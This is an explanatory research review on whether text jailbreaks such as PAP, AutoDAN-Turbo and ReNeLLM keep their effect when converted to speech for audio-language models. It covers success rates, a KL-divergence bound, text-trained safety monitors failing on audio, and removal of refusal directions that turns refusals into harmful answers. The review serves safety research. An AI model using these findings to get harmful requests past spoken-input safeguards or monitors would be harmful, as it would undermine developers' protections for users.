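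All three jailbreaks lose some of their effect in speech but remain far more harmful than the plain spoken request, which averages 0.05. By contrast, on Qwen2-Audio and the other early models, DAN and ICA usually did no better than the plain spoken request.

InteractiveOmni accounts for nearly all of PAP's average loss. On the other four models, PAP averages about 0.81 in both text and audio. AutoDAN-Turbo falls from 0.85 in text to 0.76 in audio on those four, and ReNeLLM falls from 0.72 to 0.51, so only ReNeLLM has a large loss outside InteractiveOmni. Each score is based on 100 requests, so differences of a few hundredths, such as PAP's small gain on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, could easily be due to chance.

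How the prompts were spoken made little difference on the Qwen models. Chen, Yu and colleagues repeated the PAP test with five voices, three speaking speeds and three TTS systems, and the spoken scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.89. One of the systems was XTTS-v2, which Chen, Song and colleagues had used in the study where spoken jailbreaks averaged only 9.1%. With XTTS-v2, PAP scored 0.89, 0.86 and 0.82 on the three Qwen models. The TTS system is therefore unlikely to explain why the two studies' results differ so much.

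The two studies have no jailbreaks in common, so their different results may not be due to the newer models, though that is the obvious explanation. The later study leaves out DAN, ICA and DeepInception, so it can't show whether those prompts would now work when spoken. PAP had already transferred well to older models in *JALMBench*, but that test used 40 versions of each prompt, while the later study used only five persuasion techniques. ReNeLLM is more informative about the models because its loss of success when spoken varies so much between them.

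### Weaker answers without refusals

Chen, Yu and colleagues also scored every response by keywords, and the loss looks very different by that measure. The three attacks look equally successful in speech, and almost as successful as in writing. PAP falls from 0.98 in writing to 0.94 in speech, AutoDAN-Turbo from 0.97 to 0.94, and ReNeLLM from 0.99 to 0.94.

The keyword list here has 20 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Keyword matching counts a vague or irrelevant answer without any of these phrases as a successful jailbreak, but StrongREJECT should give it a low score.

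Refusal phrases became only three to five percentage points more common when the jailbreaks were spoken. Even if every extra refusal replaced a fully harmful answer, these refusals would account for just 0.05 of the 0.26 drop in ReNeLLM's score, 0.04 of PAP's 0.10 and 0.03 of AutoDAN-Turbo's 0.19. On this rough estimate, most of the drop must come from responses that contain no listed refusal phrase but are less harmful than the responses to the written jailbreaks.

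Some of these could be refusals worded differently. "I won't help with that" and "I'm unable to do this" contain none of the 20 phrases. A harmful story in which a character says "sorry" would also wrongly count as a refusal. The paper doesn't sort the weaker responses into hidden refusals, misunderstandings and vague answers, so their proportions are unknown.

Keyword scoring can be badly misleading when a model doesn't understand its input, as an additional test on Qwen3-Omni showed. The test used whole requests encoded in Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Written prompts scored 0.44 by keywords and 0.37 by StrongREJECT. When the prompts were spoken, the keyword score rose to 0.99, but the StrongREJECT score fell to 0.02 because the attack had stopped working.

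Base64 treats capital and small letters as different symbols, but TTS software normally pronounces them the same. Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to this kind of loss. However, a second encoding, which replaces each character with its numerical ASCII code, also fell from 0.58 to 0.09. Numbers have a standard pronunciation, so the model may have been unable to decode a long list of them from audio.

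### Prompts tuned for text

The researchers generated each jailbreak by querying the target model with text, then converted it to speech. ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo could revise a prompt up to 20 times, and PAP had up to five rounds. The spoken prompts therefore used wording that had been refined to work as text.

A search like this can exaggerate the transfer gap even if speech doesn't make the prompts less effective. If a prompt works half the time as text and the search stops when it succeeds, the text result counts as a success, although the same prompt would fail half the time on a second try. The spoken attempt is also a second try, so some prompts will fail in speech only because they succeeded by luck the first time. The usual control is to rerun the finished prompts as text, which the main comparison doesn't do.

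Another experiment in the paper comes close. Chen, Yu and colleagues found text prompts that worked on Qwen3-Omni, more than 70 of which scored at least 0.75, and gave them to the other four models as text and as speech. Neither form had been tuned to those models. The table compares the results with those of the main experiment, averaged over the same four models.

| Jailbreak | Prompts found on the model being tested | Prompts found on Qwen3-Omni |
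|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.71 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.86 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.67 → 0.38 | 0.73 → 0.48 |

When AutoDAN-Turbo used prompts from another model, the gap between its written and spoken scores shrank from 0.23 to 0.04, because its score fell by 0.24 in writing but only 0.05 in speech. We would expect this if much of its written advantage came from tuning the prompts to one model's text input. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and GPT-4o-audio, the borrowed prompts even scored higher in speech than in writing.

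The gaps for PAP and ReNeLLM hardly change, so the search doesn't explain them. PAP's gap again comes mostly from InteractiveOmni, where the borrowed prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.40.

The prompts in this control had still succeeded as text on Qwen3-Omni, which belongs to the same family as two of the other models, so the selection would still favour any wordings that suit written input in general. A search done entirely in speech might find different prompts. The spoken scores therefore measure how well text jailbreaks work after conversion to speech, rather than how vulnerable the models are to spoken attacks overall.

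### What ReNeLLM loses in speech

ReNeLLM's prompts often look like unfinished computer code, with quotation marks, brackets and line breaks separating the task from the material the model should work on. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe three ways speech can disrupt this structure. The TTS software may drop a symbol or read out its name, the model may treat a comment in the code as part of the conversation, and without line breaks or indentation the whole prompt may sound like ordinary prose. The model might then explain or paraphrase the code, whereas the written prompt would have led it to fill in the harmful details.

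This explanation fits the difference between ReNeLLM's keyword and harmfulness scores, because a model that explains a task instead of completing it produces no refusal phrase and little harmful content. The researchers also measured the models' internal states and found that they differ greatly between the spoken and written versions of these prompts.

Losing the formatting doesn't affect every model equally, though. The share of the effect that survives in speech (the spoken score divided by the written one) is 42% for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, 58% for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 84% for Qwen3-Omni and 86% for GPT-4o-audio. In the AdvBench repeat, the share was 94% for Qwen3-Omni but only 68% for GPT-4o-audio, so the GPT-4o-audio result is less certain.

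In the main experiment, each model received prompts found on that model, so some may have received recordings that were easier to follow. The borrowed prompts remove this difference because all four models should have received the same ones. Spoken ReNeLLM scored 0.26 on InteractiveOmni, 0.44 on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 0.55 on GPT-4o-audio and 0.65 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while the written scores varied less, from 0.64 to 0.81. The higher spoken scores show that synthesis does not remove everything the jailbreak needs. A strong model can evidently reconstruct enough of the task from an imperfect spoken version.

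The loss begins in speech synthesis, but its size depends on the model. Better TTS software would help reduce the loss from synthesis. Even with today's software, ReNeLLM's failure on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni models is poor evidence that it would fail on a more capable one. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that ReNeLLM still works on Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-audio because those models understand audio better.

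Qwen3-Omni differs from Qwen2.5-Omni in size, encoder and training, so comparing the two models doesn't show which change mattered. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes two relevant changes. The developers mixed text with other kinds of data from an early stage of training and trained the new encoder on 20 million hours of audio, most of it for speech recognition.

### Why InteractiveOmni is different

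The results for InteractiveOmni, an open model from SenseTime, resemble those for the older audio models. PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM scored between 0.68 and 0.94 as text but no more than 0.35 as speech. In the repeat on AdvBench, AutoDAN-Turbo fell even further, from 0.98 to 0.21.

Between 92% and 96% of the model's responses to the spoken jailbreaks contained no listed refusal phrase, compared with 38% of its responses to plain spoken requests. The jailbreaks apparently suppressed the usual refusals, but the model still produced little harmful content. It may not have followed the jailbreak's argument, or it may have discussed the scenario without answering the request inside it.

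Chen, Yu and colleagues conclude that InteractiveOmni's training didn't bring speech and text close enough together, and their internal measurements support this. But Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *InteractiveOmni* that the model rivals leading systems such as Kimi-Audio at understanding audio and holding spoken conversations. If so, the model isn't generally bad at speech, and the problem may lie in something that ordinary benchmarks seldom test, such as following a long spoken prompt.

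The training data may be one reason. According to Tong and colleagues, speech recognition made up about 188,000 hours of the model's audio training, roughly three-quarters of the total. They prepared about 11,000 hours of spoken conversation, largely by converting written questions to speech. A model trained this way could become good at recognising words and answering fairly simple questions but have little practice with complicated spoken instructions.

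The recordings may also have been too long for InteractiveOmni. Its encoder comes from Whisper, and Tong and colleagues write that they prepare audio much as Qwen2-Audio does. Nesterenko and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio cuts recordings off at 30 seconds. It is unclear whether InteractiveOmni's software does the same or splits long recordings into pieces, as Voxtral's does.

A 30-second cutoff would affect many of these prompts, because 30 seconds holds only about 74 words at the pace of the jailbreaks spoken to ChatGPT in 2024. A longer persuasive prompt would lose its ending, perhaps including the request. A shortened recording would also leave the model in a different state from the full text, so the internal measurements couldn't show whether the cutoff or poor training caused the difference. Chen, Yu and colleagues don't discuss a possible cutoff or report how long their recordings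 were.

In the speed test, PAP's score on InteractiveOmni rose from about 0.25 at 0.8 times normal speed to 0.35 at normal speed and 0.42 at 1.2 times. This may be a sign that the model cuts off long recordings, since faster speech would fit more of the prompt into a fixed window. A 45-second recording, for example, would last 56 seconds at the slow speed and 37.5 at the fast one, so the share within the first 30 seconds would rise from 53% to 80%. Scores on the two Qwen2.5-Omni models did not rise steadily with speed. Scores on Qwen3-Omni did rise, from 0.82 to 0.89, even though it accepts much longer recordings. Changing the voice at normal speed moved InteractiveOmni's score between about 0.27 and 0.39, almost as much as changing the speed did, so the trend could be due to chance.

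A simple check would be to play the model a harmless recording of the same length and ask what the speaker said in the last few seconds. If it couldn't answer, the jailbreaks' failure would have more to do with the input software than with how well the model relates speech to text.

### Length limits on the other models

A cutoff is much less likely to have affected the other four models. The news article *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights* gives a limit of three minutes per audio file for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, enough for about 440 words at the pace of the ChatGPT recordings. It also lists a total limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-4o can take up to eight minutes of audio (according to *BLAB*), and Qwen3-Omni can take up to 40 minutes.

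These limits aren't always exact. *LongAudioSpan* gives Qwen3-Omni up to 80 minutes of audio, twice the limit stated in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*. The difference hardly matters for jailbreaks that take a minute or two to read aloud.

Qwen3.5-Omni can take even longer inputs, up to ten hours of audio and 256,000 tokens according to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. These limits are consistent, because ten hours of audio at 6.25 vectors a second comes to 225,000 vectors. A one-minute jailbreak would take only 375 vectors, a quarter of what Qwen2-Audio would need for a minute of audio if it could accept that much.

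### Models released since

Alibaba has released two newer generations since the models in this study: Qwen3.5-Omni and the system described in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). OpenAI has replaced its voice mode with GPT-Live. As of October 2026, no published test appears to compare text jailbreaks with their spoken versions on any of these systems. It is therefore unknown whether better audio understanding has made spoken jailbreaks even more effective, or whether developers have added safety training that prevents this.

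The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) names two benchmarks that convert established text jailbreaks to speech, *JALMBench* and AJailBench. Both first appeared in 2025, before the newest of these models existed.

The closest later test is *SpeechJBB* (2026), which covers nine models, including Qwen3-Omni, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's newer Gemma 4 E4B. It studies harmful speech that switches between languages, so its results can't be used to measure how much less effective a text jailbreak becomes when it is converted to speech.

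*SpeechJBB* reports that when Audio Flamingo 3 was played jailbreak prompts directly, it described or analysed the recording instead of responding to the request. The researchers had to make it transcribe the speech first and then answer the transcript, which in effect turned it into a cascade. Roh and colleagues had found that Audio Flamingo 3 complied with only 7.7% of plain spoken requests. Some of the other 92.3% of responses may have been descriptions of the recording rather than refusals, in which case the low compliance rate would overstate how well the model had learned to refuse.

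## Theory and measurements of the models' internal states

Persuasive prompts kept nearly all their effect when spoken to the Qwen omni-models, but lost more than half of it on InteractiveOmni. Chen, Yu and colleagues explain both results with what they call the Alignment Curse, the principle that the more similar a model's internal states are for the spoken and written versions of a prompt, the more similar its behaviour will be, including unsafe behaviour.

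An internal state is the list of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each position in its input. "Alignment" here means that speech and text lead to similar states. A model can have this kind of alignment without safety alignment, the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and vice versa.

### Why similar states limit the difference in behaviour

The argument assumes that speech and text reach a common set of layers in the language model, and that the same computation then turns either one into an answer. Let z be a state in those layers and f(z) the probability that the model goes on to give an unsafe answer. Written prompts produce one distribution of states, P_text, and their spoken versions produce another, P_audio. The chance of an unsafe answer is the average of f over the relevant distribution, so

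gap = |average of f over P_audio − average of f over P_text|.

Because f is the same in both averages, any gap between them comes from a difference between the two distributions. A standard measure of that difference is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't be larger than the TV. It equals the TV when f is 1 for every state that is more common in speech and 0 for every other state, or the reverse.

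Total variation is hard to estimate from a limited number of examples, so Chen, Yu and colleagues replace it with KL divergence, another measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Pinsker's inequality connects the two, which gives the full bound:

gap ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

Suppose there were only two kinds of internal state, one that always led to a harmful answer and one that never did. If written prompts produced the harmful kind 70% of the time and spoken prompts 50% of the time, the gap in harmful-answer rates and the total variation distance would both be 0.20. The KL divergence from text to speech would be about 0.087, so the bound would be √(0.087 / 2), or about 0.21, only slightly above the true gap.

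At a KL of 2, the bound reaches 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out from there on. Chen, Yu and colleagues call a KL of 2 the "curse line", but it comes from the choice of inequality, and nothing in the models has to change there. Another standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, limits the gap to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is 0.93 at a KL of 2 and 0.98 at 3.33, though these limits are too weak to be useful.

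The bound also means that a gap of a given size requires a KL of at least 2 × gap². For example, AutoDAN-Turbo's gap of 0.61 on InteractiveOmni implies a KL of at least 0.74, if the scores are accurate and the assumption about shared computation holds.

The bound limits differences between speech and text in either direction, which the word "curse" obscures. In *JALMBench*, the DAN jailbreak worked far more often on Gemini in speech than in writing. A closer match between speech and text would have brought the two success rates closer together, probably by making the spoken version less effective. Matching the two more closely helps a spoken attack only when the written version works better.

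### Estimating the distance

The true distributions are unknown, so the researchers estimate the KL divergence with a classifier. They collect states from written prompts and from recordings of the same prompts, then train a logistic regression to tell which is which. If the classifier gives a state a probability s of having come from audio, the odds s / (1 − s) estimate how many times more common that state is in speech than in text. The estimate is the average log of those odds:

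KL ≈ average of log(s / (1 − s)) over the audio states.

A classifier that can't distinguish speech from text gives every state a probability of 0.5, so the odds are 1 and their log is 0. A KL of 2 corresponds to typical odds of about 7 to 1 that an audio state came from audio, and a KL of 3.33 to odds of about 28 to 1. The researchers score the classifier only on states that weren't in its training data, so it can't score well by memorising examples.

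A state has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier trained on few examples can find differences that are due to chance. To reduce this problem, the researchers first compress the states to 15 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. They chose 15 by testing on artificial data from two identical distributions, for which the correct estimate is zero. The estimate was 0.006 with 15 dimensions and 0.85 without compression, an error large enough to raise the bound from 0 to 0.65.

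The estimates also stayed fairly stable under small changes to the method. They ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 with 13 to 17 dimensions, and were 0.02 or 0.03 with three kinds of classifier. However, these checks used a case where the distance was small. High values are less certain because the method keeps the classifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1, which caps the estimate. Values around 3 may show little more than that the classifier could nearly always recognise speech.

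### The bound compared with the results

The table lists the estimates, the bound, and the measured drop in StrongREJECT score. The bound applies to these scores as well as to probabilities, because its proof holds for any quantity between 0 and 1.

| Model | Jailbreak | Estimated KL | Largest gap allowed | Gap on JailbreakBench | Gap on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
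| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 2.93 | no limit | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.28 | no limit | 0.47 | 0.54 |

None of the gaps violates the bound, but a violation was possible in only two of the six rows. The bound is also loose in those two rows, especially for AutoDAN-Turbo, where it allows a drop of a third of a point on a scale that ends at 1.

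The size of the KL is a poor guide to the size of the gap. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM's KL is 15 times AutoDAN-Turbo's. ReNeLLM lost more on JailbreakBench, but AutoDAN-Turbo lost more on AdvBench. The KL estimates probably come from the JailbreakBench prompts, so the AdvBench comparison assumes that the KLs would be similar there. ReNeLLM had less to lose on AdvBench because its score for written prompts was only 0.54. As a share of the written score, ReNeLLM kept 74% in speech and AutoDAN-Turbo kept 77%. The theory gives no reason to expect such similar losses from such different KLs.

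ReNeLLM's results on Qwen3-Omni show that a jailbreak can transfer to speech even when the model's internal states for the written and spoken versions aren't close. Chen, Yu and colleagues write that ReNeLLM's KL divergence stays above 2, where the bound no longer limits the gap between written and spoken scores, yet on Qwen3-Omni the spoken version scored 84% as high as the written one. They present closeness only as a sufficient condition for transfer. They also suggest that stronger models may keep the two versions of a ReNeLLM prompt close enough, which doesn't fit easily with a KL divergence above 2.

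Transfer can be good even when the KL is high. If a model's states for speech and text differed only by a fixed marker added to every audio state, a classifier could recognise speech perfectly and the estimated KL would be high. But if later layers ignored the marker, the model would answer speech and text identically.

### What a small estimate leaves open

A KL of 0.02 between compressed states is limited evidence that speech and text lead to the same states, because discarding dimensions can lower the true KL divergence but never raise it. For example, two sets of points may overlap completely in 15 dimensions and lie far apart in a sixteenth. The bound of 0.10 for PAP would need to use the KL of the full states, which could be much higher than 0.02.

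Principal component analysis selects the 15 dimensions with the most variation, whether or not they affect refusals. The compressed comparison could therefore miss a difference between the spoken and written states along a direction that varies little but strongly affects the answer. High estimates are safer in this respect, because the distance in the full space is at least as large as the distance in 15 dimensions, apart from errors in the classifier.

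It also matters which state the researchers measure, because the bound requires z to contain everything about the prompt that can influence the answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues specify a state's position only for a separate plot, which shows the last token of the prompt in the last layer. That state determines the first token of the answer, but the model also uses stored states for the rest of the prompt to produce each later token. Two versions of a prompt could therefore have the same final state and both start the answer with "Sure", but then lead to different content.

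Comparing the whole set of stored states wouldn't solve the problem. A spoken prompt usually fills more positions than the written one, so a classifier could tell speech from text by length alone. If the lengths never matched, the two distributions wouldn't overlap, the KL divergence would be infinite and the bound would rule nothing out. The proof is correct, but nobody has shown that its conditions hold for these models. The measurements test the looser idea that prompts with similar final states tend to produce similarly harmful answers.

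### Layers, voices and added noise

On most of the models, the estimated KL divergence between speech and text is high in the early layers, which still carry much of the difference between sound and writing, and falls in the middle and later layers. For PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, it drops below 2 in those layers on both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and on Qwen3-Omni, but not on InteractiveOmni.

The curves for PAP had much the same shape across all the voices, speaking speeds and TTS systems that Chen, Yu and colleagues tested. The mismatch in InteractiveOmni therefore doesn't depend on one unsuitable voice, though the researchers didn't test human speech.

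Recordings with a higher estimated KL tended to keep a smaller share of the jailbreak's score in speech. Across several recordings of the three jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.96 on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and −0.94 on the 7B version, where −1 means that all points lie on a falling straight line. Across PAP recordings on four open models, it was also −0.96.

These correlations look stronger than the evidence behind them. Recordings of one jailbreak on one model tend to have similar distances and similar scores, so each of the first two correlations is in effect based on three jailbreaks, one of which lies far from the others. The third is based on four models, one of which, InteractiveOmni, is also far from the rest. A straight line will closely fit two well-separated clusters whatever the reason for the separation.

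Few of the original recordings had a KL between 1 and 2, so the researchers added noise to produce intermediate distances. Within single combinations of model, jailbreak and TTS system, the correlations ranged from −0.89 to −0.98. Pooling the results for each model gave correlations of −0.84 for the 3B version and −0.77 for the 7B version.

This is better evidence, because the wording of the jailbreak stays fixed while the distance changes. But noise also makes the words harder to recognise. A model that can't make out a request will give a less harmful answer, and its states will differ more from those for the clean text, even if the distance itself has no effect on its behaviour. Testing harmless questions with the same amounts of noise would show how much of the decline came from the model failing to understand the words.

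### Refusals should carry over too

The bound also applies to safe behaviour. If a written prompt produces an unsafe answer with probability at most ε, its spoken version does so with probability at most ε + √(KL / 2). With a true KL of 0.02, a jailbreak that succeeds 5% of the time in writing could succeed at most 15% of the time in speech.

A close match between a model's internal states for spoken and written requests can therefore protect the model if its refusals work well in text. If LLaMA-Omni's states had matched more closely, for example, more of its refusals of written requests in *JALMBench* should have carried over to speech.

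Chen, Yu and colleagues also tested whether safety monitors trained on text would work on audio. The monitors were small classifiers that used a model's internal states to flag harmful prompts. For each model, the team trained one linear classifier and one small neural network on written prompts, then applied both to written and spoken prompts. The table gives F1 scores for text, then speech. A high F1 score means that a monitor catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms.

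| Model | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.71 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.73 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.80 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 |

The monitors lost the most accuracy on InteractiveOmni, as the theory would suggest. Qwen3-Omni fits the theory less well. On that model, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo kept at least 94% of their written scores when spoken, but the neural network monitor's F1 score fell by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.16 drop on InteractiveOmni. A developer can't assume that a text-based monitor will transfer to speech as well as the attacks do.

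### A shared direction for refusal

Foo and Lee found that refusals of spoken requests depend mainly on the inherited text model, which is independent evidence that speech and text share some of the same mechanisms. At each layer they tested, they subtracted the average state for harmless spoken requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction in the space of states. They then removed that direction from the states and measured how far the first word of the answer still leaned towards refusal ("I'm", "Sorry") rather than compliance ("Sure", "Here").

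In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered this refusal score by 7.10, from 6.85 to just below zero. Removing it at the point where audio enters the language model lowered the score by only 0.013. Removing random directions had almost no effect at either place.

Foo and Lee also calculated the direction from written prompts alone. When the model processed speech, removing this text-based direction lowered the refusal score 99% as much as removing the speech-based one. When it processed written prompts, removing the speech-based direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text-based one. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76, where 1 means they point exactly the same way.

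The direction represents phrasing as well as harmfulness, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79, which was still far larger than the effect at layer 8. The recordings were also synthetic readings of written prompts, and Foo and Lee note that the model might form something like an internal transcript before it refuses.

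Their results give another reason for caution about the KL estimates. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing it there hardly changed the refusal score. A classifier can therefore detect a difference that has little influence on the answer at that layer, and the classifier that tells speech from text may be doing the same.

The KL estimates may also fail to predict what the rest of an answer contains if they use the state that determines the first token. Removing the direction changed the first-token refusal score by similar amounts in four models, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral, 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA2.5.

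Research on images has found a shared component that, unlike the harmless marker in the earlier example, affects refusal. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) used refusal directions from text to make three vision models refuse harmful images. The directions carried over, but both safe and unsafe images produced internal states that pointed towards refusal. Strengthening the direction at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model reject 96.4% of safe inputs. The researchers used randomly coloured pictures to estimate the component common to all images, then subtracted it, which separated safe images from unsafe ones much better. Audio may have a similar component, but these tests covered only images and video.

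The evidence on older audio models is less consistent. Lin and colleagues plotted Qwen2-Audio's internal states and found that harmful and safe spoken questions were separated, starting in the early layers, in a pattern quite unlike that for text. They concluded that speech states were unsuitable for steering the model towards refusal, and derived the steering direction from text instead. A direction that Foo and Lee derived from speech worked well on Qwen2.5-Omni, so the problem may be specific to Qwen2-Audio or to the steering methods that Lin and colleagues tried. Tone of voice may also matter. In an exploratory analysis of Qwen2-Audio, *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) associated emotional delivery with states that pointed away from refusal.

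### Similar states and different answers

*Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that, on ordinary questions, the similarity between models' internal states for speech and text correlated strongly with the difference in performance between the two inputs. A score for how well individual speech and text tokens matched correlated even more strongly with that difference.

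Similar internal states for text and speech don't guarantee the same answer. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four models the same questions in both formats. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% of a set of reasoning questions correctly in text and 59.9% in speech. Its states for the two versions were similar in the middle layers, but in the last six layers its preference for the correct answer over the alternatives diverged between the two formats. On questions it got right in only one format, this preference was stronger in that format.

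This is consistent with the bound, because Hsu and colleagues used a different measure of similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of relationships within each set of states and is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the whole set. Two sets can therefore have a high CKA and still be easy for a classifier to tell apart. The result does show that similarity in the middle layers doesn't prove that a model will treat speech like text.

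The late layers can also draw on the states of the whole spoken prompt, not just the last one. Hsu and colleagues measured how widely Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention just before it answered. In layers 23 to 28, it typically took 3.7 times as many tokens to account for 90% of the attention with speech as with text. Changing the attention in these layers while keeping the input fixed altered how strongly the model separated the possible answers. This supports the objection that the final state in a middle layer doesn't contain everything that matters.

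The drop in performance from text to speech varied with the task. Qwen2.5-Omni did equally well in text and speech on navigation questions, but fell from 89.6% in text to 52.0% in speech on puzzles that required it to follow a chain of statements about who was telling the truth. Speech might likewise weaken a jailbreak with many dependent steps more than a persuasive argument with one main point. That would fit the difference between ReNeLLM and PAP, but nobody has tested it on jailbreaks.

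Making speech states statistically more similar to text states can destroy information that the model needs. In an exploratory test, Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech states at the input layer so that their averages and spread matched those for text. Accuracy on the reasoning questions dropped from 62.3% to 46.8%. The same adjustment at the last layer reduced it only to 61.2%.

Some developers train a model to respond to speech as it or another model responds to the same text. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes several of these methods, two of which use KL divergence between the outputs. If this training succeeded on harmful prompts, both refusals and weaknesses to jailbreaks would carry over from text to speech, even if the model's internal states for the two still differed. The effect on jailbreaks would be harder to predict if the training used only harmless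 questions.

### Mismatch as an explanation for failed jailbreaks

Hsu and colleagues found that speech and text states matched only weakly in Qwen2-Audio, where the DAN jailbreak always succeeded as text and always failed as speech. In InteractiveOmni, speech and text states are also far apart, and jailbreaks lose much of their effectiveness when spoken. Representation mismatch is therefore a reasonable description of what happens in models where jailbreaks transfer poorly.

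A high KL is less satisfying as an explanation, because it could result from missing brackets, a recording cut off after 30 seconds, an encoder that blurs similar words, or too little training on speech.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by also giving the same model a transcript of each recording as text. For ReNeLLM on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, if the transcript's states were as far from the original prompt's states as the audio states are, most of the distance would probably come from what TTS software and transcription do to the formatting. If the transcript's states stayed close to the original prompt's, the loss would have to occur in the audio encoder or in the way the language model handles the encoder's output.
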